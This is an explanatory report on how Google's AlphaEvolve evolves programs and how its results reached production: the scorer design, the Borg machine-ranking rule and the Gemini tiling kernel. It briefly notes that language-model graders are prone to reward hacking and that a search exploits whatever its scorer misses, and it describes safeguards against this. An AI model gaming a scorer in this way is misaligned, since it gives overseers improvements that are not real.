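# How AlphaEvolve's programs reached Google's production systems, and what was checked on the way

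## AlphaEvolve and the steps from a scored program to a running system

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, that improves computer programs. Large language models, the kind of AI that writes text and code, propose changes to a program. Separate software runs and scores each changed version, and the models then propose further changes to the better ones. Google has applied the system to open problems in mathematics and to its own computing infrastructure, and reports that some of the resulting programs now help run its data centers and train Gemini, its family of language models.

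A high score means only that a program did well on its test. Before the program schedules real jobs or becomes part of a chip, people have to decide that the test was good enough or add more checks, and then release the program. Google has published a fair amount about AlphaEvolve's search for programs and much less about these later steps.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described it in a white paper of the same title. By then, Google's data centers had already used a scheduling rule from an early version for over a year. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, a 2023 system called FunSearch, evolved single Python functions of some 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines. In December 2025 Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other firms, opened a private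 preview, which Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) described in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported on the first year in *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The service opened to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

### The search loop

The user starts with code that runs. Two comment lines, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and the code initially between them is the seed program. The rest of the file stays fixed and connects those parts. The seed program must be complete, but Novikov and colleagues say it can be as crude as single-line functions that return constants of the right type.

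From there, a controller program repeats one cycle. It draws a candidate (one version of the program) from a database of the search's results so far, along with a few other candidates as inspiration. It puts these into a prompt, usually with their scores, and adds instructions on how to propose a change. The user can supply background such as equations, code snippets or whole research papers. The models can also write part of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve then evolves alongside the programs in a second database.

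A Gemini model responds to the prompt with edits, each pairing an exact passage of the current code with its replacement. If the code is short, the model can rewrite the whole block instead. Novikov and colleagues used two models together: Gemini 2.0 Flash, because its speed yields many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, because it occasionally produces a much better suggestion. Cloud customers can also combine up to two models, including newer ones, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

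The controller applies the edits to produce a new candidate and sends it to the scorer, which Google calls the "evaluator". The scorer runs the candidate and returns numbers. The candidate and its numbers are stored in the database and can be used in later prompts. If the search always built on the single best candidate, it would soon produce only small variations on one early success. The database therefore uses ideas from two older methods in evolutionary computing, one that keeps the best candidate of each of several kinds and one that lets populations evolve separately.

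Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. In one variant, for example, the models always received the original seed program instead of improved versions. Each removal made the results markedly worse with the same amount of computation. The white paper contains no such comparison for the infrastructure problems, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributed to the programs Google uses.

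A tutorial from Google shows the whole cycle on a small problem. The task is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, to maximize the sum of their radii. The seed program arranges the circles in rings around the center. AlphaEvolve may rewrite the code that places and sizes the circles, but not the code that checks for overlaps and computes the score, which lies outside the markers. A candidate whose circles overlap or leave the square scores minus infinity. Gemini then receives a line of text describing the error, so that the next candidates can avoid it.

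### The scorer as a function

In mathematical terms the scorer is a function h that maps a candidate p to a list of numbers:

h(p) = (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

AlphaEvolve maximizes these numbers by convention. To reduce a quantity such as running time, an engineer returns its negative, so 12 milliseconds becomes −12 and a score of −10 is an improvement. The function h is usually written in Python and can be tiny or enormous. In a search for large graphs with a certain property, h runs the candidate to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. For other problems, h might train and test a machine-learning model. Novikov and colleagues considered about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible if many machines share the work. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends that customers keep each evaluation to about ten minutes or less.

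When h returns several numbers, there may be no single best candidate, since one can be faster and another more accurate. Engineers can combine the numbers into one beforehand, for instance as w₁A − w₂L − w₃M, where A is accuracy, L is delay and M is memory use. The weights then set how much extra delay is acceptable for a point of accuracy. Engineers can also return the numbers separately, in which case the database keeps the best candidate on each metric, along with the compromises that no other candidate beats on one metric without doing worse on another. Novikov and colleagues found that extra metrics often helped even when they cared about only one. They guess that candidates which excel in different ways make the prompts more varied.

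Running the full test on every candidate wastes computing, because many candidates are broken or plainly worse than their parents. AlphaEvolve therefore offers an optional cascade. The user arranges the tests in order of difficulty, and a candidate goes on to the next one only if its results on all the earlier ones were promising enough. Under this design, a candidate that does poorly on the easy tests is dropped even if it would have done superbly on the hard ones, so the choice of early tests and the marks needed to pass them also affects the outcome.

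Some qualities of a program, such as its simplicity, are hard to measure with a formula. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade candidates on such qualities, then either add the grade to the other scores or discard candidates that fail. Google Cloud warns customers against the simplest version of this, in which a language model applies a written rubric during the search, because it is "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". Reward hacking here means that candidates get higher grades without getting better. Google Cloud suggests instead showing an expert pairs of results, recording which of each pair the expert prefers, and fitting a statistical model to those choices. The fitted model then serves as a fixed formula.

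Under all of these options, a person decides what counts as better. The commercial service makes this division of labor explicit. Google provides the models, the database and the software that builds the prompts, while Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes the customer responsible for designing the scorer. The customer also runs the scorer on machines they choose and sends back only the scores and any comments. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication for software developers, stressed that this takes a lot of work, because a team has to build a scorer that captures every property it cares about, and the search will exploit anything the scorer doesn't measure.

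Google's guidance is not quite consistent on how strict a scorer should be. In its guide to choosing a target, Google Cloud tells customers to make correctness a gate, so that a wrong candidate fails however fast it runs. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* also recommends heavy penalties, but allows partial credit on the grounds that a candidate that passes four out of five tests is closer to correct than one that passes none. Partial credit is a sensible way to guide a search, but it means a candidate can fail a test and still get a respectable score, so anyone taking a candidate out of the database should check whether it failed any tests.

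### From the best candidate to daily use

AlphaEvolve's published loop ends with a program. In the API reference, a candidate reaches its final state, "completed", once its scores are in the database. The documented calls create a search, start or resume it, hand out candidates, take in scores and list the results, but none deploys a program. According to Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices*, the customer retrieves the top candidate, or a lower-ranked one with more suitable trade-offs, and builds it into their own system. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists deployment as the last of four steps, after defining the problem, writing the scorer and running the search.

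Deployment is therefore a separate human decision, although it could technically be automated. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons that let an AI coding assistant configure a search, run it and help merge the best result into the user's code. A customer could presumably also write a script that released each new best program automatically, but the customer would still be deciding, once and in advance, to trust the scorer.

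A more cautious team can take up to five steps after the search. These steps come from Google's accounts of separate results, its advice to customers and ordinary engineering practice. Google has not described them as a single procedure.

1. Held-out test. The team runs the winner on held-out data, cases that it kept away from the search. A candidate can score well by fitting the peculiarities of the cases used to select it, and fresh cases help to expose this. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends the step for every winner.
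2. Verification. Engineers establish that the program's output is right, for which a good score on speed is no evidence. Tests on sample inputs give some assurance, while a proof can cover every input. A few changes are correct by construction, which means that the surrounding system allows only valid results, whatever the new code returns.
3. Human review. Somebody who knows the system reads the code and considers what the tests left out, including whether colleagues will be able to maintain it. Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* ask customers to review results thoroughly but do not go into what a reviewer should look for.
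4. Rollout. The team releases the change to production machines, usually in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it can reach the rest.
5. Measurement in use. After the release the team compares the behavior of the live system with what the scorer led it to expect.

Novikov and colleagues document some of the five steps for each infrastructure result, but never all five. For the scheduling rule, they report a held-out test, a rollout and measurements afterwards, but no code review. For a circuit in one of Google's chips, they report verification and a check by the chip's designers. Steps they do not mention may still have taken place. Large software firms routinely review code, for example, and the team had little reason to mention it in a white paper about a search method.

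### What Google says is in use

Google's infrastructure results, listed below, have reached different points on this path. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip. Tiling means dividing a large matrix operation into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory. The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is Google's own chip for machine learning, and Spanner is a Google database.

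| Result | Gain that Google reports | Status that Google claims | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule for data centers | 0.7% of fleet-wide computing resources recovered, on average | In production across the whole fleet | Novikov and colleagues; Google DeepMind, May 2025 |
| Tiling rule for a kernel that trains Gemini | Kernel 23% faster on average; Gemini's training time 1% shorter | In production | Novikov and colleagues |
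| Arithmetic circuit in the TPU | Unnecessary bits removed; no figure for area or power | Integrated into the design of an upcoming chip | Novikov and colleagues |
| Circuit design for next-generation TPUs, not further identified | No figure | Integrated into the chip's silicon | Google DeepMind, May 2026 |
| Attention kernel for a transformer, a common kind of neural network | Kernel 32% faster; surrounding steps 15% faster | Reported only as a speedup | Novikov and colleagues |
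| Cache replacement policies | Two days' work in place of months; no performance figure | Reported as a discovery, with no statement of deployment | Google DeepMind, May 2026 |
| Compaction rule for Spanner | 20% less data written to storage per unit of data requested | Reported as an improvement to Spanner, with no account of a rollout | Google DeepMind, May 2026 |
| Compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | Reported as a reduction, with no statement of deployment | Google DeepMind, May 2026 |

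Google is the source for every entry, and its wording became less precise over time. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues wrote that two of the rules were in production. A year later Google DeepMind called AlphaEvolve "a core component of our infrastructure", which describes the tool but does not establish that any particular cache policy or compiler strategy is running. The Spanner change is probably live, because the account describes improved efficiency in a working database, but Google DeepMind gives neither a release date nor the conditions under which it measured the 20%. The Google Cloud posts of December 2025 and July 2026 repeat figures from the earlier accounts and add no measurements from Google's own systems.

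## The machine-ranking rule in Google's cluster scheduler

The scheduling rule for data centers is the easiest result in that table to examine because Novikov and colleagues print all seven lines of its code. The rule is part of Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. It scores each machine that could run a job, based on the job's needs and the machine's free capacity, and Borg ranks the machines by these scores.

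The word "score" has two uses here. Borg uses its rule to score machines whenever a job needs a place to run. During the search, AlphaEvolve used a simulator of Google's data centers to score versions of that rule.

### How Borg places a job

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg after more than a decade of use. Borg manages machines in groups that Google calls cells. The median cell had about 10,000 machines of many sizes and types. To run a program, an engineer submits a job and states how much CPU, memory and disk space it needs. A job can consist of many copies of the program, and Borg places each copy separately. Novikov and colleagues use "job" for whatever is being placed, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

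New jobs wait in a queue, which the scheduler works through from the highest priority to the lowest. It places each one in two steps:

1. Feasibility. The scheduler looks for machines that meet the job's conditions, such as a particular type of processor, and have enough resources. Resources held by less important jobs count as available.
2. Scoring. The scheduler rates the feasible machines and picks the best one. If that machine is too full, Borg kills less important jobs on it, starting with the least important, until the new one fits. The killed jobs go back into the queue.

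Rating every machine in a large cell would take too long, so the scheduler examines machines in random order until it has found enough feasible ones, then picks the best of those. A scoring rule therefore ranks only a sample, which may not include the most suitable machine in the cell. The scheduler also stores scores for reuse and rates identical copies of a program only once. With these shortcuts, Verma and colleagues could place a cell's whole workload from scratch in a few hundred seconds, whereas the same calculation without them had not finished after three days.

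In 2015 the score combined several considerations. Borg tried to kill few jobs, and only unimportant ones. It favored machines that already had the job's software, since installing software took about 80% of a job's startup time. It spread a program's copies across machines so that no single fault, such as a power failure, would take them all down. It also tried to pack jobs well, which is the part AlphaEvolve's rule deals with. Novikov and colleagues write that Borg picks the machine with the highest number from the rule "among other objectives", but they don't name the other objectives or give their weights.

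### Stranded resources and bin packing

Packing is difficult because a job needs CPU and memory on the same machine. Suppose a machine has 16 CPUs and 16 GiB of memory free (a GiB is about a billion bytes), and every arriving job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GiB. Two jobs use up the memory, so no other job can use the remaining 12 CPUs until one of the two finishes. These CPUs are stranded resources, meaning free capacity of one kind on a machine that has run out of another. A data center with many such machines needs new hardware sooner than its total free capacity would suggest.

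Novikov and colleagues treat the task as a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. Here the containers are machines and the items are jobs. Each job has two sizes, one for CPU and one for memory, and both must fit. No known fast method always finds the best packing, and Borg also has to place each job without knowing which jobs will come next. It can't easily correct a poor placement later either. In 2015 it generally did not move running jobs between machines, and could only kill them and start them elsewhere. Borg therefore needs a heuristic, a short rule that quickly makes a good choice without guaranteeing the best one.

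The version with only CPU and memory is a simplification, because Borg also tracks disk space, disk access rates and network ports. A machine can run out of any of these while it still has CPU and memory. The feasibility check can still reject a machine without enough disk space, but the evolved rule doesn't use disk space to rank the machines that pass.

Verma and colleagues describe how Borg's packing rule changed over the years. The original rule computed a single score across all resources and put each job where it raised that score the least. In practice this spread the work over all the machines, which Google's engineers sometimes called "worst fit". Each machine kept some room for sudden increases in load, but the free capacity was split into pieces too small for large jobs.

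The opposite approach, best fit, fills some machines as tightly as possible and keeps others empty for large jobs. It works badly when people misjudge what their programs need, because a tightly packed machine has no spare capacity to cover the error. It also hurts batch jobs whose owners request very little CPU so that Borg can place them easily, then rely on idle CPU to run them. Such requests were common, with a fifth of the lower-priority tasks in Google's cells requesting less than a tenth of a CPU.

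By 2015, Borg used a hybrid of the two, which Google's engineers had designed to reduce stranded resources. It packed Google's workloads about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. Google had therefore already worked on stranded resources before it applied AlphaEvolve to them, and had probably made the easiest gains. Verma and colleagues do not give the hybrid's formula. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) still relies on their paper for its account of how Borg scores machines, which suggests that Google has published little about the rule since.

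### The evolved function

The rule that AlphaEvolve found starts from two ratios:

c = required CPU / free CPU

m = required memory / free memory

Each ratio is the share of the machine's free capacity that the job would take. The printed code names them `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, which is confusing, since "residual" would normally mean the part left over. The rule then combines them:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

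The score is always negative, and the machine whose score is closest to zero ranks highest. Take a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GiB, and three machines that could run it:

| Machine | Free before | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 CPUs, 16 GiB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 8 GiB |
| B | 16 CPUs, 16 GiB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 | 14 CPUs, 8 GiB |
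| C | 16 CPUs, 64 GiB | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | −2.25 | 14 CPUs, 56 GiB |

The rule ranks C first, A second and B last. Most of B's penalty comes from m/c + c/m, which measures how badly the job's mix of CPU and memory matches the machine's. The ratio m/c equals the job's memory per CPU divided by the machine's free memory per CPU. The job needs 4 GiB per CPU. Machines A and C both have 4 GiB free per CPU, so their ratio is 1, while B has 1 GiB, which makes its ratio 4.

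If r is this ratio, the penalty is r + 1/r, or equivalently 2 + (r − 1)²/r. It has a minimum of 2 when r is 1, and it grows as the job and the machine differ more in either direction. When r is 1, the job takes equal shares of the free CPU and the free memory, so what remains has the same proportions as before. On machine B, the job would take half the memory and an eighth of the CPUs, leaving 8 GiB and 14 CPUs. One more job of the same kind would use the remaining memory and strand 12 CPUs.

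C ranks above A because of the sum c + m. Both machines match the job's proportions perfectly, but the job would take half of what A has free and only an eighth of what C has free. The rule penalizes the larger share, so it favors the machine with more room.

Best fit would do the opposite of worst fit. With two resources, a tight fit can be defined in several ways, and a simple one is to choose the machine with the largest c + m. That gives the order A, B, C, while worst fit gives C, B, A. Neither puts B last, because both rank machines by how much of the machine the job would fill, regardless of whether CPU and memory would run out together.

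The evolved rule doesn't rank an exact fit first. The job would completely fill a fourth machine with 2 CPUs and 8 GiB free, leaving nothing stranded, but that machine would score −4, below both A and C. Extra free capacity can also make up for a moderate mismatch in the ratio of memory to CPU. A machine with 16 CPUs and 32 GiB free has half the memory per CPU that the job needs, but it scores −2.875, just above A, whose ratio matches the job's exactly.

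Free capacity can make up for only so much mismatch. As long as the job fits, c + m lies between 0 and 2, but the mismatch penalty has no upper limit. The penalty exceeds 4 once the job's memory per CPU and the machine's differ by more than a factor of about 3.7 (exactly 2 + √3). A machine beyond that point ranks below every perfectly matched machine that can hold the job, even one that the job would fill completely. Machine B, with a factor of 4, is just past that point.

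For small jobs, the ranking depends almost entirely on the mismatch. A job that needs 0.1 CPUs and 0.4 GiB has the same proportions as the one in the table but takes only a tiny share of each machine. The gap between A and C shrinks from 0.75 to less than 0.04, while B still trails by more than 2. Borg's other objectives could then easily determine which of the well-matched machines is chosen.

The rule also penalizes helpful mismatches in the same way as harmful ones. Machine B has plenty of CPU for its memory, so placing a job there that needs 4 CPUs and only 1 GiB of memory would bring its remaining capacity closer to balance. The rule scores that placement −4.5625, nearly as bad as the score for the memory-hungry job. It therefore tends to preserve the proportions of a machine's free capacity, even when they are unbalanced. A rule that scored the capacity left after placement could distinguish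 the two cases.

Novikov and colleagues do not explain why this combination works well. They describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, and nothing in the arithmetic suggests that it would be the best choice for another company. One possible reason for favoring roomy machines is that a large, balanced remainder can take almost any later job, while the small remainder on A can take only small ones. The drawback is that large empty machines become scarcer, which is the same fault Verma and colleagues found in worst fit. Data on the jobs that arrive would be needed to determine which effect is stronger.

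### From the simulator to the fleet

The search started from the rule Borg already used. Novikov and colleagues do not print this seed program, so outsiders can't tell whether AlphaEvolve invented the whole formula or adjusted a term or two. The seed was probably strong. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, said in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that some of Google's best researchers and engineers had designed its scheduling heuristics.

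AlphaEvolve's scorer ran each candidate rule in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of the workloads and machines across the fleet. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* says the researchers aimed to waste fewer resources. Google has not published exactly what quantity the scorer returned. It could have been the stranded CPU and memory, the number of machines needed, or some mixture, and the choice could affect which rule scored best.

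The 2015 paper describes one such simulator, Fauxmaster. It could load the state that Borg regularly saves for each cell, and it contained a complete copy of the code that controlled a real cell, with simulated machines in place of the real ones. Google's engineers used it to investigate failures and to check in advance whether a change of settings would push out important jobs. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether AlphaEvolve used Fauxmaster, a successor or something else.

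To compare scheduling policies, Verma and colleagues took a cell's workload and removed simulated machines until the jobs no longer fit, repacking everything from scratch each time. They judged a policy better if it needed fewer machines. They tested 15 cells of at least 5,000 machines and repeated each experiment 11 times with different random numbers. For each cell they reported a machine count near the highest of the 11 results, because an administrator wants to be fairly sure that the work will fit.

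Those experiments packed the jobs that existed at one moment. They did not replay weeks of jobs arriving and finishing, partly because of the computation required; at one point the experiments were using 200,000 CPU cores. AlphaEvolve's rule has to work in a live scheduler, where earlier decisions have left machines partly full and the gaps depend on which jobs end first. "Historical snapshots" could mean that AlphaEvolve's simulator replayed jobs over time or that it also repacked single moments from scratch. If it repacked single moments, its scores would have only partly captured the effect of these gaps.

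After the search, the team tested the winning rule on recent workloads and capacity data that the search had not used. This was a good choice of held-out data because later jobs are a harder test than a random selection from the same period and closer to what the rule would face in use. The evolved rule again outperformed the production rule, though Novikov and colleagues don't report by how much. They also don't mention using a different simulator for this test. If they used the same one, the test could show that the rule had not merely adapted to particular snapshots, but any mistake in how the simulator represented a data center would have affected both sets of results.

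Google then released the rule to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that it had been in use for more than a year, so the release came in the first half of 2024 or earlier. They describe no stages in the release and do not say how the printed function became part of Borg. The function is in Python, but Verma and colleagues write that all of Borg's components were in C++, so the production version is probably a translation.

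An earlier change to Borg shows how informative a gradual release can be. Borg lends out capacity that jobs have reserved but are not using, and in November 2013 engineers wanted to know whether it could lend more. They ran one live cell for a week on the old settings, a week on aggressive ones, a week on intermediate ones and a final week on the old settings again. Returning to the old settings helped them distinguish the effect of the change from ordinary drift in the workload. Programs ran out of memory slightly more often in the two middle weeks, but the engineers decided the gain was worth it and released the intermediate settings to other cells. Google has not published a similar trial of the evolved rule, though it may well have run one.

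### What the 0.7% figure means

According to the white paper, measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. In a cell of 10,000 machines, that is equivalent to 70 machines, but the recovered capacity is scattered over the whole cell in small amounts of CPU and memory, so nobody could switch 70 machines off.

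A measurement on the live system is stronger evidence than another simulation. Kohli said in the same interview that, in general, a result needs checking in the real world unless the computational model behind the score describes reality perfectly. But Google describes the measurement in one sentence, which leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the number.

Google hasn't said how much capacity was stranded under the old rule. If it was 2% of the fleet, the new rule eliminated about a third of the waste; if it was 20%, the new rule eliminated less than a twentieth. "Computing resources" could also mean CPU, memory or some combination. The 3–5% in the 2015 paper doesn't provide the missing baseline, because it measures packing efficiency in a simulation and compares the hybrid with best fit.

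Google also doesn't report how the evolved rule's gain varied, only that it averaged 0.7%. Verma and colleagues found that cells differed a good deal in their mix of work, and that many services followed a daily rhythm. The average could therefore reflect a similar gain everywhere, or large gains in some cells and small losses in others. The gain could also vary between day and night. For their own experiments, Verma and colleagues plotted results across the cells they tested, with the range from repeated trials.

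The comparison between the old and new rules is the hardest part to reconstruct. Once the whole fleet runs the new rule, Google can't directly measure how much capacity the old rule would have stranded on the same day. Google could have compared the fleet before and after the release, but workloads and machines change over time. It could have kept some cells on the old rule for a while, but cells differ. It could also have calculated how the old rule would have packed the live workload. That calculation would need a simulator, and if it was the one used in the search, the confirmation would be less independent than it sounds.

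The reported gain of 0.7% is still plausible. It is modest, the rule clearly penalizes the kind of placement that strands resources, and Google had kept the rule in production for over a year when it published the number. Google would be unlikely to keep a change that visibly wasted its machines. The rule was therefore probably an improvement for Google, but the evidence for the precise size of the gain is much weaker, and nobody outside the company has been able to check it.

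Google has not put a price on the recovered capacity. The technology news site VentureBeat suggested savings of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, on the grounds that Google's capital spending runs to tens of billions. For example, 0.7% of $50 billion is $350 million. This calculation relies on the uncertain assumptions that each unit of recovered capacity replaces a purchase and that all of Google's capital spending is for computers of the kind that Borg manages.

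Google has not updated the figure since. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated it in December 2025, but the later lists of infrastructure results, by Novikov and colleagues in May 2026 and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius in July, leave out the scheduler. The omission doesn't mean that Google has withdrawn the rule, but the public evidence for a continuous gain still dates from May 2025. The fleet and its workloads have changed since then, which is a separate problem for any evolved rule.

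### Whether the rule is correct by construction

Novikov and colleagues argue that the scheduling decisions are "effectively correct by construction" because the evolved function only ranks machines that Borg has already found available and able to run the job.

The argument is sound but limited, and it made the ranking rule a sensible place to use AlphaEvolve. Even if a language model wrote a very bad ranking function, the function would not send a job to a machine with the wrong type of processor. The 2015 design had another safeguard, because the scheduler only proposed placements and the program in charge of the cell rejected any based on outdated information.

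But this guarantee covers only the validity of a placement, not its quality. It would hold even for a function that returned random numbers. If someone accidentally deleted the minus sign from the evolved rule, Borg would choose machine B in the example above, and the decision would still count as "correct". The evidence for quality comes from the simulator, the held-out test and the measurements after release.

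The guarantee also assumes that the function returns a usable number. A job that requested no CPU would make c zero, and the published code would then divide by zero. Borg may never pass such a job to the function, or the production version may handle the case separately, but Google has not published the code that would do either.

Whether a placement counts as valid also depends on the information Borg has. In 2015, when Borg placed a lower-priority job, it relied on estimates of how much the jobs already on a machine would use. If the estimates were too low, the machine could run out of memory later, even though the placement had passed every check, and Borg would kill or slow down lower-priority jobs. The evolved function also does not consider that jobs sharing a machine can slow each other down.

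Borg's rules allow some placements that people would regard as mistakes. In the 2015 design, the feasibility check allowed placements that required killing other jobs, and the scoring step was meant to keep such killings rare. The scoring step also favored spreading a service's copies across separate power supplies. The evolved function computes neither of these preferences, but it could affect both, depending on how Borg combines its objectives. If Borg adds them up, for example, a large packing penalty could outweigh a preference for sparing another job. A tenfold mismatch between job and machine adds 10.1 to the packing penalty, compared with 2 for a perfect match. Google may limit the penalty or consider the objectives in a fixed order, but it hasn't described the method.

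A series of valid placements can also produce a poor result. In the example, the rule puts the small job on machine C, which had 16 CPUs and 64 GiB free. If the next job needs 16 CPUs and 64 GiB, no machine has room for it, and it has to wait unless Borg can kill less important work. Best fit would have put the small job on A and left C free.

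## Kernels for training and attention

Like the Borg rule, the tiling rule for Gemini's training chooses among options that the surrounding software accepts as valid, so a poor choice should waste time but not produce a wrong answer. But Google could score the tiling rule on the real chips, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on a simulator.

### Why the block size matters

Each of the 16 entries in the product C of two 4×4 matrices, A and B, is a sum of four products, formed from a row of A and a column of B, so computing C this way takes 64 multiplications. The chip has to load the numbers from its large, slow memory into a small, fast memory before using them. If it computes one entry of C at a time and keeps nothing afterwards, it loads eight numbers for each entry, or 128 in total.

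Tiling reduces the loading. If we cut each matrix into four 2×2 blocks, the top left block of C is

C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁

The chip loads four blocks of four numbers to compute each block of C, or 64 numbers for all of C. It does the same multiplications as before, but each loaded number now contributes to two entries instead of one.

| Block size | Multiplications | Numbers loaded | Numbers in fast memory at once |
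|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64 | 128 | 3 |
| 2×2 | 64 | 64 | 12 |
| 4×4 | 64 | 32 | 48 |

The last column counts one block each of A, B and C. Larger blocks mean less loading, until they no longer fit.

The blocks needn't be square. A tiling consists of three sizes, M, N and P. A block of A has M rows and N columns, a block of B has N rows and P columns, and the resulting block of C has M rows and P columns.

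The loading can easily take longer than the arithmetic on a real chip. A TPU v5e can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to load one byte from its main memory, according to JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online book about language model performance on TPUs. If each number in A and B takes two bytes, a tiled multiplication does MP/(M + P) operations per byte loaded. For a square block of C, that is half the block's width, so the block needs about 480 rows and columns before the arithmetic takes as long as the loading.

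The size of the fast memory limits how large the blocks can be. *Writing TPU kernels with Pallas*, part of the documentation for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, gives that size as 16 MB or more and says that larger blocks are often better. A 2,048×2,048 block of C, with four bytes per entry, would fill 16 MB and leave no room for A and B.

The best size also depends on the shape of the input. With 1,024 rows, blocks of 512 rows fit exactly. With 1,030 rows, the kernel needs three such blocks, and if it pads the last one, a third of the rows it processes are empty. Blocks of 128 rows would leave only about a tenth empty, but they require more loading. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives another reason the chip matters. A 1,024×1,024 result cut into 128×128 blocks yields only 64 blocks, too few to occupy every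 core of a large GPU.

These effects interact, so engineers usually have to measure performance. *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, from the documentation of MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, recommends starting with blocks that fit in fast memory and then trying many sizes, without assuming that powers of two are best. The arrangement of the blocks also matters. In JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a tutorial for NVIDIA GPUs, changing how the kernel groups its blocks raises the use of the chip's matrix units from 63% to 69% of their peak.

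### The heuristic that helps train Gemini

Autotuning software can make these measurements by trying many block sizes for a given shape and keeping the fastest. But it has to run again whenever a researcher changes the shape, which interrupts the research. The alternative is a heuristic that calculates the block sizes directly from the shape. Novikov and colleagues call writing such heuristics by hand a major engineering bottleneck. The engineer has to understand the chip, the memory needs of neighboring operations, any extra operations built into the kernel, and the quirks of the compiler, which translates the program for the chip.

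Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the heuristic that sets block sizes for one important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training. Each candidate was a version of this heuristic, so AlphaEvolve did not edit the kernel's calculation. The scorer ran the kernel on real TPUs with each candidate's block sizes, and the search tried to minimize the runtime.

The team automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes to guide the search and held out the other half for testing. This test was less demanding than the one for the Borg rule, which used data more recent than the search data. Both halves of the kernel data came from the same collection, and some shapes in one half may have been nearly identical to shapes in the other. The results are therefore better evidence of how the kernel performs on the models that Google's researchers were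 training at the time than on later ones.

The winning heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the existing expert-designed heuristic did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues state that it is in production, so Gemini has helped speed up its own training. They don't print the heuristic's code, although they did print the Borg rule's. They also don't say whether the 23% comes from the held-out shapes or all of them, or whether shapes that occur often in training count for more in the average. A plain average could hide a slowdown on some shapes.

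The two percentages allow a rough estimate of how much of the training time this kernel takes up. Let f be its share before the change. "23% faster" could mean that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, in which case it needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time:

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 1%, so f ≈ 5.3%

It could also mean that the runtime fell by 23%:

f × 0.23 = 1%, so f ≈ 4.3%

The white paper uses the word "speedup", which suggests the first reading. But in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov said the team had optimized the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, which suggests the second. The choice of reading affects the share less than the rounding does. If the true saving in training time was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the share could be as low as 2% or as high as 8%.

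Both calculations assume that the average over shapes reflects the kernel's actual use and that every second saved in the kernel shortens the training run by a second. Large training runs often move data between chips while they calculate. If the kernel sometimes finishes early and then waits for data, part of the gain is lost and the kernel's real share is larger than the estimate.

If the kernel took about 5% of training time, as estimated, even eliminating that time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. Larger savings would have to come from other parts of the training program. A 1% saving is still valuable on a long run, since it amounts to one day in a hundred. However, Google hasn't said which Gemini model the figure refers to or whether anyone measured it on a complete training run. Novikov and colleagues call it a "corresponding" reduction, so they may have calculated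 it from the kernel's share.

Google's two accounts differ on how much engineering time the search saved. Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper that it replaced "several months" of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments, but in the announcement they write that it replaced weeks of expert effort. They don't explain the difference. Both accounts also compare human work with machine time. People still had to write the scorer and collect the shapes, and the experiments used TPUs that could have done other work, but Google gives no figures for this preparation or the TPU time. The safest conclusion is that the search was considerably quicker than tuning by hand, by an unknown factor.

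### Whether tiling leaves the result unchanged

Novikov and colleagues write that the kernel stays correct by construction, because AlphaEvolve changes the tiling and not the underlying mathematical operation. In exact arithmetic this is right, because every product enters its sum exactly once whatever the block size. The claim also depends on the existing kernel handling every block size correctly, including partly filled blocks at the edges. A new heuristic might choose a size that nobody had used before and expose an old bug.

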